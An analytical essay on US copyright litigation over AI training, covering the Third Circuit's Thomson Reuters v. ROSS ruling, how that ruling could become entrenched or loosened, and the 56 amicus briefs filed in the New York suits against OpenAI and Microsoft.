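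Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected mainly to the court's treatment of merger. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. If a judge writes that a contract requires an offer and an acceptance, an editor summarising the point accurately in one line has few ways to word it. Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, which supports the objection. Bibas had replied that a point of law can be expressed in many ways.

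The objection is stronger against the general statement that headnotes are original than against the result for Ross. Bibas had limited the infringement ruling to headnotes whose copied wording differed markedly from the opinions, so there was evidently more than one way to put each point. That limit excluded headnotes that repeat a judge's words almost exactly, but a small publisher may not know which ones those are without checking them one by one, as Bibas did.

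This part of the ruling applies to anyone in the circuit who copies editorial summaries of public documents, whether they use generative AI, another tool, or no computer at all. The disclaimer about generative AI reassures chatbot makers, but it doesn't help someone building a free digest of court decisions.

### How the ruling could become hard to undo

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the law professor Oona Hathaway explained why early rulings can last even when a different rule would have been better. A process is path-dependent if its result depends on earlier steps. Courts are path-dependent by design, since judges start from earlier decisions.

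Hathaway described several patterns. Sometimes each step in one direction makes it harder to turn back, as when more and more typists learn the same keyboard. Sometimes a long stable period ends in a short burst of change before the law settles again. Sometimes the order in which courts face questions determines the answers.

The order of the cases mattered a good deal. Thomson Reuters sued two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a closed search tool reached an appeals court before any chatbot did. If the appeal in the authors' case against Anthropic had come first, the judges would have considered a general-purpose model trained on millions of books, and might have started from the idea that learning patterns is a new use. A later court would then have had to explain why a search tool like Ross's was an exception, whereas now the makers of general-purpose models have to explain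 why they are different from Ross.

The ruling has its most direct effect in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where it is binding. Delaware matters more than its size suggests, because many American companies are incorporated there and a copyright owner can usually sue a company in the state where it is incorporated. The company can ask for the case to be moved, but it has to persuade the judge.

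Judges elsewhere, including in New York and California, do not have to follow the ruling, but it is the only appeals decision on AI training that lawyers can cite, and a busy judge may adopt reasoning that three others have already approved. The ruling has already come up in the New York case against OpenAI.

Licences could entrench the ruling without any further judgment. In an invented example, a licence for some training data costs a developer $3 million. Fighting a lawsuit costs $1 million, and losing costs another $5 million. If the developer has a 70% chance of winning, fighting costs $2.5 million on average, so refusing the licence is cheaper. If the ruling cuts that chance to 50%, fighting costs $3.5 million on average, and the developer buys the licence.

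Because that developer's case never reaches court, judges can't use it to reject or refine the rule. The licence purchase also strengthens the next copyright owner's case. Bibas counted harm to a possible market for training data, and real sales would show that the market exists and what buyers pay. Judges who agree with Chhabria that the argument from lost licence fees is circular would not count those sales as evidence of market harm.

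A licence may also outlast the ruling that prompted it. A company that agreed to pay for five years will normally have to keep paying even if a higher court reverses the ruling after two. It may not even want a reversal, because that would help small competitors that cannot afford a licence.

Judges and legislators also become reluctant to change a rule once companies have built products and hired people in reliance on it. The cable companies benefited from this reluctance between 1968 and 1976. Thomson Reuters and Relx may now invest more in editorial material, or build AI tools on it, because they can be more confident that rivals cannot train on it. Thomson Reuters had already used its headnotes to train a Westlaw search feature.

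Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that delay favours the status quo. Delay helped Westlaw, which kept selling subscriptions during six years of litigation while its challenger, Ross, closed. In the chatbot cases, delay has instead helped the developers, which kept training and selling models while copyright owners sued them. A court that wanted to stop them now would have to consider the effect on a vast number of users. Although precedent in the Third Circuit favours copyright owners, the widespread use of chatbots increasingly favours developers elsewhere.

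Lock-in can help, as it did when the protection Sony won in 1984 lasted long enough to benefit later inventors. It is more worrying when judges chose the rule without hearing from the people it affects, or in an unusual case. The judges in this appeal heard from many people, so the unusual facts are the greater concern.

### What could loosen it

The fair use ruling is fairly narrow, which gives other developers some protection. A developer who does not compete with the source has a good chance of being treated differently. The originality ruling is much broader, and not competing with the source does little to protect people who copy summaries of public documents.

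Later courts can also distinguish a case, meaning they decline to follow it because the facts differ. Earlier in 2026, the Third Circuit's decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* had shown how much the facts matter. A standards organisation tried to stop a company from posting technical standards that had become part of the law. The judges refused to block the posting because the company was likely to win on fair use, even though it was a business and copied whole standards. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* cautioned that the decision was "not a green light for AI training" and that the result could still change at trial.

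Ross and Thomson Reuters both filed extra briefs on *UpCodes* in May 2026. The two decisions give lawyers in the circuit one example on each side: copying the law itself so that people can read it, and copying a rival's notes about the law to replace the rival. Many AI products fall somewhere between them, so a small developer can make a respectable argument but still has to pay a lawyer to present it.

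Legal search developers can also work around the ruling. Ross needed people to write thousands of questions, and headnotes gave them a quick start. A developer today can have a language model draft questions directly from the public opinions, so the precedent may do less harm to legal search than the amici feared.

A split between circuits would do more to reopen the question for everyone. If the appeals court for California or New York treated training as a separate, transformative purpose, trial judges in other regions could not regard the Third Circuit's approach as settled, and the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take a case. But a split requires a second appeals ruling, and settlements like Anthropic's end the cases that could produce one.

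Congress can override the Third Circuit at any time, as it did with the piano-roll ruling after the industries reached a bargain. In the AI dispute, film studios, publishers and record companies face equally powerful technology companies, and no bargain is in sight. Even a quick statute may leave part of an early ruling in place, as the 1909 Act did. For the next few years, the possibility of an override is the weakest of the four replies.

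Within days of the decision, Ross announced that it would ask the Supreme Court to review it, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). On 7 October it told the Third Circuit that it would first seek rehearing by the full court, and asked for three more weeks, until 3 November, to prepare its petition (PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026)). Thomson Reuters did not object. In the petition, Ross argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

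No decision on the petition had become public by early December 2026. Appeals courts rarely grant such petitions, though a new legal question of national importance has a better chance than most. If the full court agreed to rehear the case, it would normally set aside the September opinion, which would then not bind trial judges in the circuit while the rehearing was pending. Supreme Court review would be less likely, and the justices might first ask the Solicitor General for advice, as they did twice in *Google v. Oracle*.

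Either route depends on Ross, which has sold nothing since 2021. If Ross settles or stops paying its lawyers, the ruling will stand, because the amici supporting Ross cannot appeal.

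## The OpenAI copyright case and its 56 amicus briefs, 2025–2026

Outsiders have filed 56 amicus briefs in the New York copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, which are still before a trial judge, compared with 22 in the Ross appeal. These suits are the hardest example to reconcile with the argument that courts make rules without hearing from the people affected.

### A dozen suits before one judge

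The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Authors who had already sued OpenAI in California tried to intervene in these New York suits. A New York judge denied their request, so OpenAI had to keep litigating in several courts at once (Ridgway, Faigen and Sim, *Judge Denies Plaintiffs Effort to Intervene in New York Copyright Actions*, 2024).

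In April 2025 a panel of federal judges combined a dozen suits and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In this arrangement, called multidistrict litigation, one judge supervises discovery and decides motions in related suits from different districts. Any suit that still needs a trial normally goes back to the court where it began.

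The news plaintiffs include the Times, the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If a court counted each as a separate work, the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

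A group of book authors, including George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, wants to represent a class, which Judge Stein had not certified by 20 November 2026 (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Authors Alliance). Until he does, a fair use ruling binds only the named authors and leaves others free to sue, as Judge Chhabria's ruling for Meta did.

In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying their works for training, sometimes from pirate sites, and that ChatGPT's answers can infringe too. OpenAI replies that the training was fair use and the answers do not infringe (Albanese 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*). Microsoft makes the same fair use argument about the model behind its Copilot assistant (Law360,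 *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The title of the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2026) for partial summary judgment indicates that the book authors want a ruling on only some of the issues. In October the news organisations told Stein that the companies wanted a world in which they could freely copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

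Kang reported no decision on these motions by 20 November. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the ruling will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training a language model is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

An earlier ruling in the case already matters to outsiders. Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI broke section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks, by ignoring Ziff Davis's robots.txt files, which website owners use to ask automated programs to avoid some pages. The court dismissed the claim because such files are "merely requests" and do not control access. Researchers and archivists who collect web pages can now cite that reasoning, and website owners who relied on robots.txt have one fewer legal argument, though the ruling does not bind other courts.

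### The White House and the Justice Department

In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, with recommendations for Congress. The administration said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material does not break copyright law, but it recommended that Congress leave the fair use question to the courts. It also encouraged Congress to consider helping copyright owners license their works collectively, as long as the legislation did not address when a developer needs a licence.

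Congress eventually replaced the courts' rulings on piano rolls and cable television with legislation. This time the president asked Congress to stay out of the central question. The US Department of Justice then urged Judge Stein, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September, to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text violates copyright law.

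The department filed under 28 U.S.C. 517, which lets it send lawyers to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a pending suit. Sag explains that the filing works much like an amicus brief, except that the government does not need the judge's permission. Trial judges have also held that the statute sets no deadline. Stein does not have to follow the department's advice or answer it.

A year earlier, in October 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a technology advocacy group, asked President Trump for an executive order telling the department to oppose large classes in AI copyright cases and "heavily compounded" statutory damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). The department's filing concerned fair use and did not discuss class certification, so the request explains little of the filing's content.

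The department divided the making of a chatbot into collecting text, training a model on copies of it, and letting users question the model. It argued that each use needs its own analysis, and it defended only training. It left open whether collecting works from pirate sites or reproducing an article in an answer might be unlawful.

On the first fair use factor, the department argued that a newspaper article informs its readers, whereas the copy used in training helps a model learn patterns of vocabulary and syntax. It compared this use to *Google v. Oracle*, in which exact copying had also served a new purpose. On the fourth factor, the department argued that training reveals nothing to the public, so the training copy cannot replace the article for any reader.

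Much of this filing is about people who are not parties. The department warned that if training required licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and that most of the money would go to old media companies with large archives. It mentioned researchers, start-up publications and a writer with a background in physics teaching who had used a language model in criticising the Times's reporting on data centres. In the earlier invented example, nobody told the judge that most small projects could not pay for a licence. Here the federal government made a similar argument for small developers, although it gave no figures on how many could pay.

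The department also argued that, even if the plaintiffs win, a small number of answers reproducing articles could not justify an order that cut off other uses of ChatGPT. Limiting the order this way would protect many users who have never asked ChatGPT about the news.

### The attack on market dilution

The department spent several pages on Chhabria's theory of market dilution. It called his discussion dicta, since Meta had won anyway, and noted that the parties had barely argued the issue. In its view, he had merged training and output into one use, then counted competition from new books that copied no protected expression. Copyright does not protect genres, so a new mystery does not infringe an old one just because both have a detective. The department cited an article on this point by Edward Lee, a law professor who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World and later filed an amicus brief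 himself.

The department gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argued that under Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published. Judge Alsup had made a similar comparison to schoolchildren, which Chhabria had already answered.

The argument for treating training separately is stronger. In the Google Books appeal, the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein, considered searching, snippets and the libraries' copies one at a time. But the judges also asked what the scans were for. OpenAI trains its models so that they can write, and four weeks after the department's filing the Third Circuit judged Ross's training by the product it led to. Stein could reasonably judge training separately or together with what the models write.

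The department also dismissed the Copyright Office's draft report on AI training, which had endorsed a similar theory of dilution. It noted that the Register was challenging her removal and cited *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. By the same reasoning, Stein need not defer to the Justice Department's interpretation.

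Lowenstein Sandler called the department's departure from the Office's position a "sea change". The Office had looked at where the training material came from, what the model was for, what safeguards it had and whether licences were available, while the department asked the court to consider training in isolation. The Office had asked for public comments before it wrote its report, but nobody had a formal chance to comment on the department's filing. Public comment gave people on both sides a chance to correct the Office's facts, though it doesn't make the Office right about the law.

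The department's argument is also in some tension with the president's March framework. The department told Stein that whether AI justifies rewriting copyright principles is a question "best left to the People and their elected representatives", but the framework had asked Congress not to answer that question while the courts were considering fair use. If Congress and Stein both follow the advice they were given, authors who want a new rule for AI will not get one from either.

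### How outsiders get into a trial court

An outsider who wants to file an amicus brief in a trial court asks the judge for permission, usually attaching the proposed brief. The judge can accept it, refuse it or set conditions. In April 2025 such briefs were still rare in trial courts, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). Among AI copyright suits, only the authors' case against Meta and a music publishers' case against Anthropic had drawn any. Nobody had filed one on Anthropic's fair use motion in *Bartz*, although it raised the same issue as Meta's motion. The blog suggested that a brief by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet might have prompted others to file in the Meta case, and it predicted that amicus briefs would be filed in Stein's court too.

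Some judges now set terms for amicus briefs in advance. In San Francisco, Judge Charles Breyer is hearing *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, in which authors are suing over the Mosaic language models, now owned by the software company Databricks. He issued an order on 22 June 2026. The publishing associations AAP, N/MA and STM relied on that order and on appellate Rule 29 when they disclosed, in their *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), that no party or its lawyer had written or paid for their brief. Breyer seems to have borrowed at least part of the appeals courts' disclosure requirement, though no national rule required him to.

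The associations filed on 27 August. The same day, technology trade groups argued in *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) that the purpose of copyright is progress, not protectionism. Digital-rights advocates filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). Breyer had scheduled a hearing for 30 October.

That was also the deadline for amici in New York. Between 28 and 30 October, dozens of groups and individuals asked Stein for permission to file briefs (PayAuthors, *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases*, 2026). On 6 November he accepted 56, which Kang says is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court.

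The parties' final briefs were also due on 6 November. The parties had a week to read the amicus briefs, check the facts in them and reply, while finishing their own arguments. At 25 pages each, the 56 amicus briefs would come to 1,400 pages. Stein has more time than the parties did, but he does not have to answer any of the briefs.

### Who filed

Of the 56 briefs, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight support neither side. The table gives examples of each kind of filer.

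| Kind of filer | For the plaintiffs | For OpenAI and Microsoft | For neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators, publishers and their representatives | Association of American Publishers; News/Media Alliance; record companies; actors' and writers' unions; the filmmaker Ken Burns | Authors Alliance; the writer Kevin Kelly; the composer Michael Wall | Creative Artists Agency, with the Human Consent Foundation |
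| Technology companies and investors | A group of AI start-ups | Midjourney and Runway; trade groups; Khosla Ventures | The venture capitalist Michael Moritz |
| Scholars | Copyright professors; the economist Joseph Stiglitz | Lee and Tushnet; Joshua Gans, a professor of strategic management; three computer scientists | Sag; Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman |
| Libraries and advocacy groups | Open Markets Institute; PEN America | Library associations with the American Council of the Blind; Electronic Frontier Foundation | Wikimedia Foundation; Center for AI and Digital Policy |

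This list includes many people with no claim in the suits, among them writers on both sides. Kelly and Wall, for example, make a living from their work and still support OpenAI. Someone who heard only from the named plaintiffs might have assumed that all authors wanted the same ruling.

Mike Knoop, Daniel Lowd and Douglas Schmidt were the only computer scientists to file in support of OpenAI, and they shared one brief. In Google's case against Oracle, 83 computer scientists signed a single brief for Google. It is surprising that so few joined the OpenAI case, because many researchers train models or depend on models that others release.

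On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that supported its view of fair use, including the Justice Department's. The excerpts covered nearly every brief on its side, and none came from an open-source software project or a group of ordinary ChatGPT users. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not mention the briefs supporting the news plaintiffs. It did quote Sag, who had filed in support of neither party.

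Open-source developers may have stayed away because they expected OpenAI to make their argument for them. Some may also have been afraid to describe their training data to a court, since authors had used Meta's openness about Llama against it in a complaint. They had indirect support from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups that filed for OpenAI with the Developers Alliance, and from the Justice Department, which wrote about developers who could not pay for licences. But nobody in that selection could write from experience about the costs of running a volunteer project.

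The American Council of the Blind came closest to speaking for a group of users. It filed jointly with the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Alliance and two library associations, so one brief represented both people who may depend on AI tools to read and the industries that sell those tools. Sharing lawyers makes it cheaper for a small group to take part, but harder to tell which arguments matter most to that group.

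None of these filers represented the people whose 20 million ChatGPT conversations OpenAI had to give the publishers.

Some filers had an obvious financial interest. Khosla Ventures is an early investor in OpenAI, and Midjourney is defending suits by film studios and artists over the training of its own models. Midjourney and the video-generator company Runway argued in a 35-page brief that training on copyrighted works brings large public benefits. A judge can easily take such interests into account when the filer's name reveals them.

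Financial interests are harder to identify when an association files a brief. The American Prospect (2025) reported that the Chamber of Progress received money from the chipmaker Nvidia and from the venture capital firm a16z, which has several AI start-ups in its portfolio. The group's chief executive is a former Google lobbyist. A statement that no party paid for a brief, like the one the publishing associations made in California, would not reveal such donors. On the other side, publishing and news associations depend on members who would profit from licence fees.

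The same organisations tend to file briefs in each case that raises the question. All eight organisations behind the three August briefs in the Mosaic case also filed in New York. They already had the lawyers and the arguments, so a second brief cost them much less than a first would cost a newcomer.

### What the outsiders added

The Chamber of Progress found that at least 44 of the 56 briefs discussed market dilution, and even more discussed licensing markets. Both issues were already central to the case. The briefs are most useful where the filers took positions that neither side wanted to take.

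The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. OpenAI defends both practices and the news plaintiffs attack both, so neither side had a reason to propose this distinction. The foundation has an interest in both positions. Wikipedia's volunteers write text that anyone may reuse, but the site also needs readers, and some may stop visiting if a chatbot reproduces its pages. Advocate General Szpunar was likewise more sympathetic to publishers on a chatbot's answers than on its training.

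Sag also took positions that did not match either side's interests. In his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argued that training was highly transformative and that dilution, a collective harm, is a poor fit for rights that belong to individual authors. But he accepted that "indirect expressive substitution" might sometimes count as market harm, and that it might matter whether the developer had lawful access to the works. He thought taking books from unsavoury sources should count under the fourth factor, not as a separate use. This gave Stein a third option for treating pirated copies, on which Alsup and Chhabria had disagreed.

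Stein can use these ideas because the parties' motions already cover training, answers and pirated copies. The research on Supreme Court briefs suggests that he would probably be less likely to use a brief that raised an entirely new issue.

The most useful disagreement among the amici was over whether AI companies could practically license training material. The Association of American Publishers and its co-filers argued that fair use should not excuse copying where licensing is practical. Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, took no formal side but argued that training licences were workable. Sag argued that licensing at internet scale is impossible, and that a deal signed to get access or avoid a lawsuit does not prove that a wider market exists. The Justice Department took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible.

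These claims are more compatible than they sound. A developer can negotiate with a large publisher that owns a million articles, and several publishers have signed such deals, but it cannot find and pay everyone who has written a blog post. A ruling that required licences for everything would therefore help well-organised owners more than scattered ones, and would be harder on a university laboratory than on OpenAI.

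The groups that filed briefs also disagreed about competition. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group, argued for the news plaintiffs that copying without a licence is itself a competition problem. The Justice Department thought that requiring licences would leave model-making to a few giants. AI start-ups filed in support of the plaintiffs, while Engine supported OpenAI. Requiring licences would benefit start-ups that already pay for their data, because their rivals would have to pay too, but not those that train on free web pages. A judge who wants to protect small companies would therefore have to decide which ones to protect.

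The Copyright Alliance and the Justice Department drew opposite lessons from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to a magazine. Because the photograph could serve the same purpose, the Supreme Court held that the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, favoured Goldsmith. The department cited the decision to show that judges must examine each use separately. The Copyright Alliance thought it had significantly weakened the older fair use decisions that OpenAI relies on, and tried to show that the rulings on Google Books and Google's copying of Java involved different circumstances. The plaintiffs' lawyers could have argued all of this themselves, though they had limited space in their own briefs.

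Other amici considered how the ruling could affect later cases. Authors Alliance argued that market dilution was "ordinary competition" and that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A theory that Stein adopted because of chatbots could later affect a human author who learned from other people's novels. The parties have less reason to worry about this than a group whose members write books.

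Outsiders can supply arguments more easily than evidence. The authors who sued Meta lost partly because they lacked evidence on dilution. In the New York case, the plaintiffs had a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. Stein struck it from the evidence in October 2026, after OpenAI argued that the study's author had failed to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request, according to Albanese.

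Actors' and writers' unions still raised the issue in an amicus brief, quoting an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would worry genre fiction writers who sell on Amazon. The quote shows what the employee expected, but not how many sales anyone lost. Novelists who weren't parties to the suits may have cared most about the study, but they had no right to defend it.
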